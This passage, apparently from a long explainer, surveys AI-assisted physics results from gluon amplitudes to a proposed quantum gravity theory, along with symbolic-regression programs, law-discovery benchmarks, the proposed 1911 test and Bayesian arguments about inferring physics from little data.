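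It may take years to establish how much the formula matters. Parke and Taylor hoped for a result that would be "a theorist's delight", according to 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026). After they found one, it took about ten years for a few people to start building on it, and another ten for the field's leading figures to pay attention.

### From gluons to gravitons

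The same physicists then wanted to see how much a model could do with less help. According to OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*, they gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of the gravitational field. Latent Space describes the prompt as simple and says the model produced 110 pages.

The resulting preprint, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), appeared in March. As in the gluon paper, the usual argument for zero fails because the convenient choice of polarisation vectors doesn't work when the λ arrows line up. OpenAI says the preprint also shows how a symmetry that Roger Penrose found in classical gravity half a century ago acts on gravitons in the simplest possible setting. Many theorists expect this symmetry to matter for quantum gravity.

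The model did more of the work of answering the question this time, but the question took little imagination, since according to the gluon paper its construction "generalizes directly" to gravitons. This too is a new result in a known theory. The calculation does not require solving quantum gravity, because the infinities that make the theory break down at high energies do not appear at tree level.

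Scientists have also used other companies' models for hard calculations. Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude on resummation, a technique for adding up infinitely many terms that are each too large to ignore. Brenner and Colwell used Google's Gemini on an integral that arises for cosmic strings, hypothetical thread-like defects left over from the early universe. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, with an addendum by the physicist Lance Dixon. Each extra loop in a diagram makes the approximation more accurate but the calculation much harder.

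### Chiral fermions and Yang–Mills theory

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, called the gluon paper "clearly journal-level research", according to NDTV. By October 2026 he had a one-year visiting position at OpenAI and had posted a long preprint, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, which he produced with GPT-6 Astra.

The paper concerns a gap in the foundations of the Standard Model. Physicists usually extract predictions from the model as a series of approximations, which do not define the theory exactly. One way to define it exactly is to replace continuous spacetime with a lattice of points, do the mathematics there, and then shrink the spacing to zero. This has worked in principle for the electromagnetic and strong forces for about fifty years. The weak force is harder to put on a lattice because it is chiral, meaning that it acts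 differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and the usual ways of putting matter on a lattice do not preserve that difference.

In 1998 Martin Lüscher found a solution for the simplest kind of chiral force, in which the particles that carry the force do not act on one another. Craig and Astra extended his method to some of the harder kinds, including the combination of forces in the Standard Model. Craig chose the problem and proposed a strategy, which he, Astra and outside experts revised several times. Astra then led the work on the proof. Craig describes the model as essential to the result in his acknowledgements, and he rewrote large parts of the text it had produced.

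Craig and his colleagues also proposed tests, which Astra carried out. Some used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Astra was checking its own work, but that matters less in the Lean tests because Lean rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. However, Lean cannot check whether the statement proved is the one physicists care about.

The result is a modest advance. It does not yet establish what happens as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero, and it probably won't help anyone calculate the effects of the weak force in practice. Craig cites nearly 60 proposals for putting chiral forces on a lattice, but only three papers since about 2000 that tried to take Lüscher's approach further. The approach may have become too laborious for people, in which case an AI that doesn't tire was well suited to it, or specialists may have had good reasons to give up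 on it.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory is more ambitious and more controversial. The Clay Institute's prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics in four-dimensional spacetime, and a proof that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence. Its models produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on September 9, 2026, and nine days later a proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force with quarks included. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a Lean version of the first proof was ready on October 16.

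At first OpenAI showed the proofs only to a group under the physicist David Gross. About a month later the group released 1,147 pages of the proofs with its own assessments. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) says the assessment of pure Yang–Mills theory mainly checks that the Lean version matches the claims made in words, and the assessments of the rest are very incomplete. The released pages also cover a chiral theory that OpenAI had described as "a unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit called that description fraudulent. The theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model, and no mechanism to break its symmetries into the separate forces that physicists observe. Woit also rejected the claim that OpenAI had solved half of the prize problem.

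Woit's complaints about the chiral theory are easy to check, since a reader can see whether it includes a Higgs field. They do not show that the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory is wrong, and the five physicists in Gross's group had accepted that proof. It is harder to tell how much of the work AI did on its own. No physicist signed the manuscript, and Woit thinks it likely that one or more helped to produce it. The gluon paper is better evidence on this question because it credits its formula and proof to particular models.

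### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

On November 25, 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted the largest claim so far, a preprint that proposes a quantum version of general relativity. He signed it alone, as a physicist at Stanford University. He also works at OpenAI, which supplied the computing power, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). The project took months and used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

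Most attempts to calculate with quantum gravity start from a fixed spacetime and study small ripples in it. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) lets the whole of spacetime fluctuate. It begins with a limited region called a causal diamond, defined by two events, one after the other. The diamond contains every place and time that a signal from the first event can reach and from which a signal can still reach the second. Its boundary has two halves, one traced out by a flash of light spreading from the first event and the other by light converging on the second. The halves meet at a surface called the corner.

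Some of Einstein's equations are constraints that the data on any surface must satisfy, so the starting conditions cannot be arbitrary. The constraints are comparatively easy to solve on a surface traced out by light rays, and Chandrasekaran solves them there before he brings in quantum mechanics. He then applies the standard method for turning a classical theory into a quantum one to the quantities that are still free. These include the gravitational waves that cross the boundary and the position and orientation of a reference frame at the corner.

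A region with no fixed spacetime also has no built-in clock, so he defines one by measuring how far a light ray travels from a point near the start of the diamond to the corner. To describe a larger piece of spacetime, he joins diamonds by adding up the contributions of every quantum state on their shared boundary.

Chandrasekaran makes four main claims for this construction:

- The sums over states give finite answers. As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and annihilate, and gets a finite formula. The usual method, which expands in powers of Newton's constant first, gives infinity.
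- A diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states.
- The theory gives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, one quarter of the area of its horizon in natural units. It also gives a small correction that Ashoke Sen had found by a different method.
- At low energies it reproduces Einstein's equations, together with the first quantum corrections.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. In a toy theory of gravity with one dimension of space and no counterpart to gravitational waves, Chandrasekaran finds infinitely many distinct states in which the clock of a limited region behaves identically. In four-dimensional spacetime, gravitational waves distort the bundle of light rays and so change the clock's reading. A limit on the reading therefore also limits how much gravitational radiation the region can contain, and he argues that this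 makes the number of states finite.

Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* lists several gaps acknowledged in the preprint. The theory describes gravity only in a vacuum. The argument that states exist inside a diamond depends on a step described in a footnote as heuristic. The theory also makes no measurable predictions so far.

Oppenheim (2026) published a detailed critique, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the next day. He considers Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the paper, solving the constraints, looks sound. But he says the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. There is more than one way to solve the constraints before the step to quantum mechanics, and different ways will almost certainly lead to different quantum theories. There are also good reasons to expect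 a different result from the older procedure, which imposes the constraints after that step, and Oppenheim says the paper does not compare the two.

Oppenheim also proposes three tests for any theory of this kind and argues that the preprint fails them all. First, the theory should derive the entropy of a black hole by counting microscopic states. The preprint uses an older, indirect argument, and its proof that the number of states is finite is circular. Second, the theory should have the central symmetry of general relativity, under which the choice of coordinates makes no physical difference. Oppenheim says the preprint imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms. Third, the theory should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible, but the preprint's argument for this relies on an energy operator that Chandrasekaran never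 constructs.

The two physicists contradict each other about the axioms. According to Chandrasekaran's introduction, an appendix shows that general relativity, in the form he uses, satisfies the axioms. Other specialists will have to work through the appendix to decide who is right.

Oppenheim also used AI, asking a swarm of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the preprint against each one. By their count, the paper solves one of 21 obstacles, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail, so this count deserves less weight than the three tests, which he argues for himself. He also defends a rival theory of gravity, as Xataka points out. That gives him a motive to be critical, but his objections are to particular steps in the argument, which other physicists can check for themselves.

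Woit called the preprint "worthless slop" in a reply to a reader, though he does not seem to have studied it. When another reader objected that it was clearly written, Woit answered that he had seen thousands of papers make similar claims about quantum gravity without success, and that the company behind this one had a record of misleading statements. Those are reasonable grounds for deciding what to read, but they are not evidence that the preprint contains a mistake. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* that he had also called the preprint a publicity stunt, but on his blog that phrase refers to the Yang–Mills release.

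The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was friendlier. In remarks that Rzeczpospolita translated, he said that the paper contains work that would once have taken years, and that this seemed like a miracle. He worried that access to tokens would become a new source of inequality in science. Before AI, he thought, such a paper would have caused less excitement and drawn less ferocious criticism. He called it an interesting project and suggested waiting to see where the next 400 million tokens lead.

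Accounts differ on how much Astra contributed. Exame says that it helped with some of the calculations and proofs, while Woit says that a machine wrote the paper. At an OpenAI event in October, Chandrasekaran described how he works with AI agents, using a different project as the example. He said that he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents develop calculations, explore alternatives and revise arguments over many rounds. He stressed that human judgement is especially important when a result goes beyond mathematics that software can check. Most of the steps that Oppenheim criticises go beyond such mathematics.

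### How the cases compare

Of these cases, Hsu's article has the central idea that most clearly came from a model, but a critic says the article is simply wrong. One case proves little, and GPT-5, the model Hsu used, is now old. The gluon formula has the firmest support, partly because people had already reduced the problem to a question with a definite answer and could check that answer independently. Chandrasekaran's preprint is the only one that proposes a new fundamental theory, and it has neither survived expert scrutiny nor been tested by experiment.

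| Case | Kind of new physics | Who did what | Verification by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's article | New result in a known theory (claimed) | GPT-5 supplied the central idea; Hsu published it | Passed peer review; Oppenheim says it is wrong |
| Gluon amplitudes | New result in a known theory | People chose the problem and solved the small cases; models guessed and proved the general formula | The authors checked it by hand and against known rules; later work refers to it |
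| Graviton amplitudes | New result in a known theory | People asked for a gravity version of the gluon paper; GPT-5.2 Pro constructed it | Preprint; the argument closely follows the gluon paper |
| Craig's chiral fermions | New result in a known theory | Craig chose the problem and the strategy; Astra led the proof | Astra ran tests, some of them in Lean |
| OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof | New result in a known theory | OpenAI's models wrote the proof; the human share is unclear | Checked in Lean and accepted by five physicists; Woit disputes what it achieves |
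| Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity | New fundamental theory (proposed) | He chose the question and assumptions; Astra worked on calculations and proofs | Unverified; Oppenheim disputes the central steps; no measurable prediction |

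## Can machines find physical laws in data?

In all these cases, people and models started from equations that physicists already had. A machine could instead start from measurements and look for a regularity that nobody has noticed. Programs have recovered known laws this way since the late 1970s, but people usually chose the right quantities for them first.

### Kepler's third law from three planets

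The standard method is symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula whose shape someone has already chosen, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches for the shape, as Fang, Jian and colleagues explain in *AI-Newton* (2025).

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early program called BACON, which used a few simple rules. If a quantity stayed constant, BACON reported it as a law. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The table gives D in multiples of Earth's distance and P in years.

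| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The planets' distance D and period P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies those two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This value is the same for all three planets to within about 0.2 percent, and the program reports that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

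Newer programs search more widely. Many start with a large set of random formulas, score each one, keep the best, and make new candidates by altering or swapping parts. Formulas usually score higher if they are short as well as accurate, because a long enough formula can fit any set of points. For instance, a parabola also passes exactly through the points for the three planets above, but it gives Saturn a period of about 33 years instead of the true 29.5.

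### What people supply in advance

BACON started with the two relevant numbers for each planet, its distance from the Sun and its orbital period. In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that choosing those numbers had been the hard part of the discovery. Kepler had Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky from a moving Earth. He had to accept that the planets circle the Sun, work out their distances from angles, and suspect that distance and period were connected. He also spent years on other ideas, such as fitting the five regular solids between the planets' orbits.

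One of Simon's own experiments supports the objection. In 1990 he and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the two columns of numbers without telling them what the numbers stood for, and four of them found Kepler's law. Kepler had been looking for such a relation since the 1590s and found it only in 1618.

Later programs worked from rawer data. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University filmed swinging pendulums and other moving devices, tracked their positions, and had a program search for quantities that stay constant during the motion. It found formulas for energy and other known laws. Schmidt and Lipson said the program had no prior knowledge of physics, but Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer later argued that its rule for scoring candidate formulas incorporated Newton's second law and its later reformulations.

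Perhaps the best-known test result belongs to AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT published in 2020. They computed a table of numbers from each of 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures and tested whether the program could recover the equation from the table. It recovered all 100, while the best program then available recovered 71. On a harder set of equations, it raised the success rate from 15 to 90 percent.

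For Newton's law of gravity, the table listed the force alongside nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses, and three coordinates for each body. The program also had the units of every quantity, and because both sides of an equation must have the same units, it could reduce the nine inputs to six. A neural network fitted to the data then showed that some coordinates mattered only through their differences, and that the dependence on the masses could be separated from the rest, which left only simple pieces to fit. The search method is clever, but the program didn't have to discover the concept of mass, because the table already had a column for each mass.

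### Altered laws

Language models pose another problem, because their training data includes Kepler's law and they can reproduce it without discovering it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by altering known laws. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of distance squared. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the alterations keep the units consistent, so a model cannot detect them by checking units.

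The benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each area has three versions of a law, three levels of difficulty for the equation, and three levels of complexity for the system around it. At the simplest system level, the agent chooses input values and gets back what the hidden law produces. At the higher levels, the law is one part of a larger system whose other equations the agent knows, so it has to work backwards from the system's output. An answer counts as correct if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, whatever the values of the constants.

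GPT-5 did best, scoring 75.9 percent overall but only 40.3 percent on complex systems, according to a summary of *NewtonBench* on the website Paper Notes. Zheng and colleagues also found that the models were extremely sensitive to measurement noise. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them perform worse, because they stopped experimenting too early and settled for a formula that fitted fairly well.

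GPT-5 is now an old model. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) tested newer models on the same 324 tasks, but without the noise that real measurements always contain, so it leaves the more serious weakness untested.

The objection to BACON applies here too. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the agent in NewtonBench already knows which variables matter. Two other tests are designed to remove some of this help. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) built *PhysGym*, a platform on which experimenters can control how much prior knowledge an agent receives. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) goes further, with simulated worlds that have hidden kinds of particles, extra dimensions, or forces that change over time. The agent places test particles, watches them move under noisy conditions, and has to work out what kind of world it is in. This is closer to Kepler's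 position, since nobody tells the agent that a hidden particle exists.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) sets a similar task in a simulated room with three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. One scene is a control that follows ordinary physics, which can show whether a model reports strange laws where there are none. Each of the other 14 basic scenes changes one physical law, and the model has to discover the change by exploring.

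### Programs that define their own quantities

Fang and colleagues, four physicists at Peking University, built AI-Newton to come up with quantities such as mass and energy on its own. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, and added random errors to the data. It started with information about the objects, their positions, the time, and the settings of each experiment. It could combine quantities using ordinary algebra and calculate rates of change.

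In each round, the program selects an experiment and a few quantities, searches for relations between them, and stores any that hold. If a quantity stays constant, the program names it and can use it in later rounds. For example, it defines velocity as the rate of change of position. To define mass, it hangs a ball from a fixed spring and records how far the spring stretches.

AI-Newton arrives at a general law of energy conservation in several steps. When balls collide elastically, it finds that the sum of mv² over all the balls stays the same, where m is a ball's mass and v its speed. This rule fails when a spring is involved, because the balls slow down as they compress it. AI-Newton then looks for a simple term that would make the total constant again, and finds one that depends on how far the spring is stretched or compressed. It adds terms in the same way for gravity near the ground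 and gravity between planets.

In up to 1,200 rounds, the program defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws on average. These included Newton's second law, although some formulas differed from the textbook versions by a harmless factor of two. The program found the laws in a different order each time, and it still found the important ones when some of the experiments were removed at random.

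Fang and colleagues' claim that AI-Newton has no prior physical knowledge is true only in a narrow sense. Its designers didn't give it the concept of energy, but they did build in the ideas that constant quantities deserve names, that an object can have a fixed property of its own, and that a failed law may need only one more term. Physicists took a long time to learn these ideas. The designers also chose 46 experiments that Newtonian mechanics fully explains, and they generated the data by solving Newton's equations. Data from a real laboratory would also reflect friction, faulty equipment and irrelevant effects.

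Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo, physicists at New York University Abu Dhabi, applied fairly simple AI techniques to historical measurements of particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. The techniques picked out the organising principles behind dozens of particles without the mathematical tools that physicists had used at the time, according to WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026). In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had independently sorted many of these particles into families based on a mathematical symmetry. A gap in one family led Gell-Mann to predict a new particle, which experimenters found in 1964.

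By then, physicists already described particles by properties such as strangeness, which they had introduced in the 1950s to explain why some particles decay unexpectedly slowly. Any program given strangeness as an input is also given much of the answer. Piantadosi told WAM that such methods could reveal particles and patterns that people have missed. So far, the Abu Dhabi study has recovered only patterns that physicists already knew.

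### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A machine could learn to predict what happens next, as language models do with text, instead of searching for formulas, and it might learn the underlying law by doing so. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on planetary motion.

In one study, researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. Kepler could also predict orbits without Newton's law of gravitation, but Newton's law explains them and applies to other problems.

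To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further, this time to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the Sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had already worked out the masses and distances would need only a few examples to learn this. The researchers then used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance at all.

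A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so a network cannot infer it from positions alone. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at two moments in each test system. The network then only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also checked that the task was possible. A very simple method that had the true masses and positions, followed by the same symbolic regression, recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

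A smaller test with three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave mostly poor results. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt described the planet as orbiting a sun but didn't identify the numbers as forces. In the example prompt that Vafa and colleagues published, multiplying the number by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives 0.0212 at both of the known points shown. A model that tried Newton's law could therefore have filled in the other values by division. Much stronger models have come out since, so this test is weak evidence about current ones.

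The transformer result is more informative, but it applies to a network with no built-in assumptions about motion. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a different kind of neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likewise argues that built-in assumptions guide what transformers learn about the world. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee that a network has found the law, and people may have to supply part of the physics before a network can find the rest.

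### A new law in dusty plasma

Physicists at Emory University took that approach with dusty plasma, whose laws nobody fully knew. A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have lost electrons, and a dusty plasma, such as that in Saturn's rings, also contains small charged grains. The grains exert forces on one another that are hard to calculate. In the laboratory, ions stream downwards past each grain and leave a region of positive charge beneath it. That region can pull a lower grain towards the upper one, while the lower grain still repels the upper one.

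Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, filmed between 9 and 18 plastic grains, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, as they moved around above an electrode. They then trained three neural networks together to reproduce each grain's horizontal acceleration:

acceleration = (pushes from the other grains) + (push from the surroundings) − γ × velocity

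One network estimated the first term, another estimated the second, and the third estimated γ, which measures the drag of the gas on that grain. On data not used to train them, the networks accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in acceleration.

The designers built a good deal of physics into the equation. It assumes Newton's second law, that forces from different grains add up, and that drag is proportional to velocity, as an existing theory says. The force between two grains can depend on how far apart they are, how high they float and how big they are, but not otherwise on where they are in the chamber. The networks had no direct measurement of size, so the physicists used each grain's average height, since heavier grains float lower.

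The physicists then fitted a standard formula for the force between charged grains to the networks' output. Two results disagreed with common assumptions:

- The force between grains fades over a distance called the screening length. Many physicists had assumed that this depends only on the plasma, but it increased with the size of the grains and varied by almost a factor of three.
- In the simplest theory, a grain's charge is proportional to its mass to the power 1/3, so a grain with twice the diameter and eight times the mass has twice the charge. The measured power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. At 0.80, the larger grain would have more than five times the charge.

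Yu and colleagues checked these results in two ways. They calculated each grain's mass once from the drag and once from the forces between grains, and the two values agreed. They also simulated grains that obey the 1/3 rule, and the method recovered the correct masses and charges. This makes it unlikely that the method itself caused the disagreement.

These results count as a new law found in data, though a modest one. The power seemed to increase with gas pressure, but that trend comes from five experiments at only three pressures. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that the screening length increases with grain size. The charged regions beneath the grains also affect the fit, so the fitted screening length is not purely a property of the plasma. No theory yet explains why the power differs from 1/3. Yu and colleagues say collisions between ions and atoms should make it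 smaller than 1/3, but most of their values were larger.

The physicists published the work in *PNAS* in 2025, and the journal later gave it a prize (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026). Justin Burton, who ran the experiments with Wentao Yu, said it showed "we can use AI to discover new physics" (Emory University, 2025). The AI gave the team a very flexible way to fit curves, so they could treat every grain as different. People chose the system, wrote the equation, fitted the final formula and noticed that the results contradicted the theory.

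### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much more demanding test, which is to "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it can independently reach something like general relativity. The quotation comes from the English version of his words in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. According to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, he described the test in a February 2026 interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore.

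Nobody has shown a model that passes, but researchers have trained language models on old text for other reasons. Hayk Grigorian trained a small model, TimeCapsuleLLM, on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. In late 2025 a group at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models whose earliest version has a training cutoff of 1913. The group mainly wanted to let historians question a model that has no information about later events.

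These models are too weak for a fair test. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the group trained it on about 80 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many. People before 1911 wrote far less than people do now, and only some of it survives in digital form. Scanning software also tends to garble equations, which matter most for this test. If such a model failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it could not do the algebra.

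Adding modern text on mathematics would help with the algebra, but it could reveal the answer. Today's textbooks on curved spaces often use general relativity as their main example, and their notation and choice of topics reflect what physicists turned out to need. Later knowledge can also get in through a misdated book or a new preface to an old one. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on sample conversations written by people or models that know modern physics. The examiner also knows the answer and can reveal part of it in a question. For example, asking a model whether gravity might be a property of space and time gives it half of the theory.

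A further difficulty with the 1911 cutoff is that the training text would already contain two of Einstein's papers on gravity. In 1907 he published the equivalence principle, which says that within a small enough region, being in a gravitational field is the same as being accelerated. In 1911 he used it to calculate that the Sun should bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The text would also contain Hermann Minkowski's description of space and time as a single four-dimensional whole, the mathematics of curved spaces, and the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

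Much of the theory would still be missing from the text. Einstein realised only in 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and he took three more years to find the right equations, which double the predicted bending of starlight from 0.83 to about 1.7 arcseconds. Deriving the new figure and Mercury's 43 arcseconds from text that contains only the old one would be an extraordinary achievement, but the model would be continuing a project Einstein had already begun. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test whether it could have begun the project itself.

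The model would also have to choose among its own answers, perhaps by calculating Mercury's orbit from each candidate theory. A physicist today would recognise general relativity in a list of 10,000 theories, but nobody in 1911 could have.

### Whether language models can make the jump

Tom Zahavy, who works for Hassabis at Google DeepMind, expects current language models to fail. He draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, induction draws a general rule from many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

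His main reason is that Einstein had almost no data to work from, since most of the evidence for general relativity came after the theory. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, so a machine looking for errors in its predictions would have found hardly any. Mercury's orbit was an exception, but astronomers thought an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, might be pulling on it. A program that looks for the simplest fix would probably add a planet before it replaced ordinary geometry.

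According to Zahavy, Einstein got past this by imagining physical experiences. A person falling off a roof does not feel their own weight. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration must be the same thing. Zahavy thinks a language model could not have found this assumption because it has never felt anything fall, but that it could plausibly have derived the rest of the theory given Einstein's assumptions. As a remedy, he suggests simulated worlds in which an AI can act and see what happens, such as those DeepMind's Genie generates.

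The history supports only part of this argument. Einstein had few observations to explain, but he knew that Newton's gravity contradicted special relativity. Zahavy says that an AI could find such a conflict in the literature, much as it finds a bug in a program. Physicists had also measured that all bodies fall at the same rate, to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory did not explain why. Both clues were available in print, and they help a scientist decide where to look.

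Zahavy's claim about the body has even less support. Einstein's remark that words played no part in his thinking describes only how one physicist experienced his own mind. Other people understood the closed box from a written description, so the idea can be expressed in text. It would take an experiment to find out whether a system trained only on text could come up with it, and Zahavy's paper does not report one. He cites Vafa and colleagues as evidence that networks can learn from data and still miss the law behind it. But their transformer was trained only on coordinates, while a language model is also trained on centuries of argument about what makes a good theory.

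Fitting data can also lead to new assumptions. In October 1900 Max Planck found a formula that matched measurements of the light from hot objects, partly by combining two older formulas that each worked for only some wavelengths. A symbolic regression program could probably have found it. Over the next two months Planck tried to explain why the formula worked, and he could derive it only by treating energy as if it came in separate portions. That assumption became the starting point of quantum theory.

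AI-Newton shows what a program might lack at that second stage. In some runs it measured mass in two ways, by how far a ball stretches a spring and by how fast a ball on a spring oscillates. The first depends on how strongly gravity pulls on the ball, and the second on how hard the ball is to accelerate. The program found that the two values were always equal and deleted one as redundant. Einstein started from the same equality and asked why it should hold. A program could easily be made to keep a list of such coincidences, but most would lead nowhere, and it would need a way to tell which were worth years of work.

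## How much physics could a superintelligence infer from little data?

Einstein began work on general relativity with only a few unexplained facts, so a better reasoner might have needed even fewer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made an extreme version of this claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). He wrote that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics. He added that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

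Yudkowsky makes this claim through a short story. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and a civilisation with an average IQ of 140 studies the pattern for decades. The first 4,194,304 bits form a picture. By the fifth picture, physicists have worked out enough of the senders' physics to predict almost exactly what they will see. Yudkowsky invented both the message and the physicists' success in decoding it, so the story illustrates his claim but is not evidence for it.

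A 2022 contest on the forum LessWrong came a little closer to a test. One member posted a file of numbers from an undisclosed program, and others worked out the program within two days. However, the file used a standard number format and contained every number the program produced, whereas three frames of an apple are a tiny and very indirect sample of what the laws of physics produce.

### Evidence in bits

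A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as data arrive. The prior is the probability it gives a hypothesis before it considers the data. For two hypotheses A and B, the rule is

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true) / (probability of the data if B is true)

Suppose hypotheses A and B start out equally likely, and the reasoner then sees something eight times more probable under A than under B. The odds become 8 to 1 in favour of A. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of evidence, so this observation provides three bits.

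Yudkowsky used this measure in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) to defend Einstein's confidence in general relativity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse contradicted the theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Picking the right theory from 100 million equally likely candidates takes about 27 bits, since 27 doublings make about 134 million. With only 20 bits, about 100 candidates would still fit. Yudkowsky argued that Einstein must have had enough evidence before the eclipse to single out the right equations, or he could not have written them down. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to think of the theory but too little to be confident in it.

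The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could have just been lucky. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that there are too many possible theories for Einstein to have found the right one by luck, and that he was right several times in a row. Yudkowsky also conceded that people remember those who reached the truth first, often on little evidence, and forget those whose armchair reasoning failed. Einstein had such a failure himself, spending roughly his last thirty years on an unsuccessful search for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism.

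Yudkowsky's better argument is that Einstein got evidence from the many other laws of physics he knew. Einstein looked for a law of gravity with the same general character. It had to agree with special relativity, for instance, and conserve energy and momentum. These requirements ruled out most of the equations he might have tried. A machine that had seen only an apple would not know any of those other laws.

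Yudkowsky also understated the role of observations. He wrote that Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to verify the finished theory, and made no mistake that further evidence had to correct. But in November 1915 Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had given up his earlier equations partly because they had given the wrong answer for Mercury in 1913. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) calls the idea that he simply followed beautiful mathematics a myth that Einstein himself did more than anyone to spread.

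### A prior that favours simple theories

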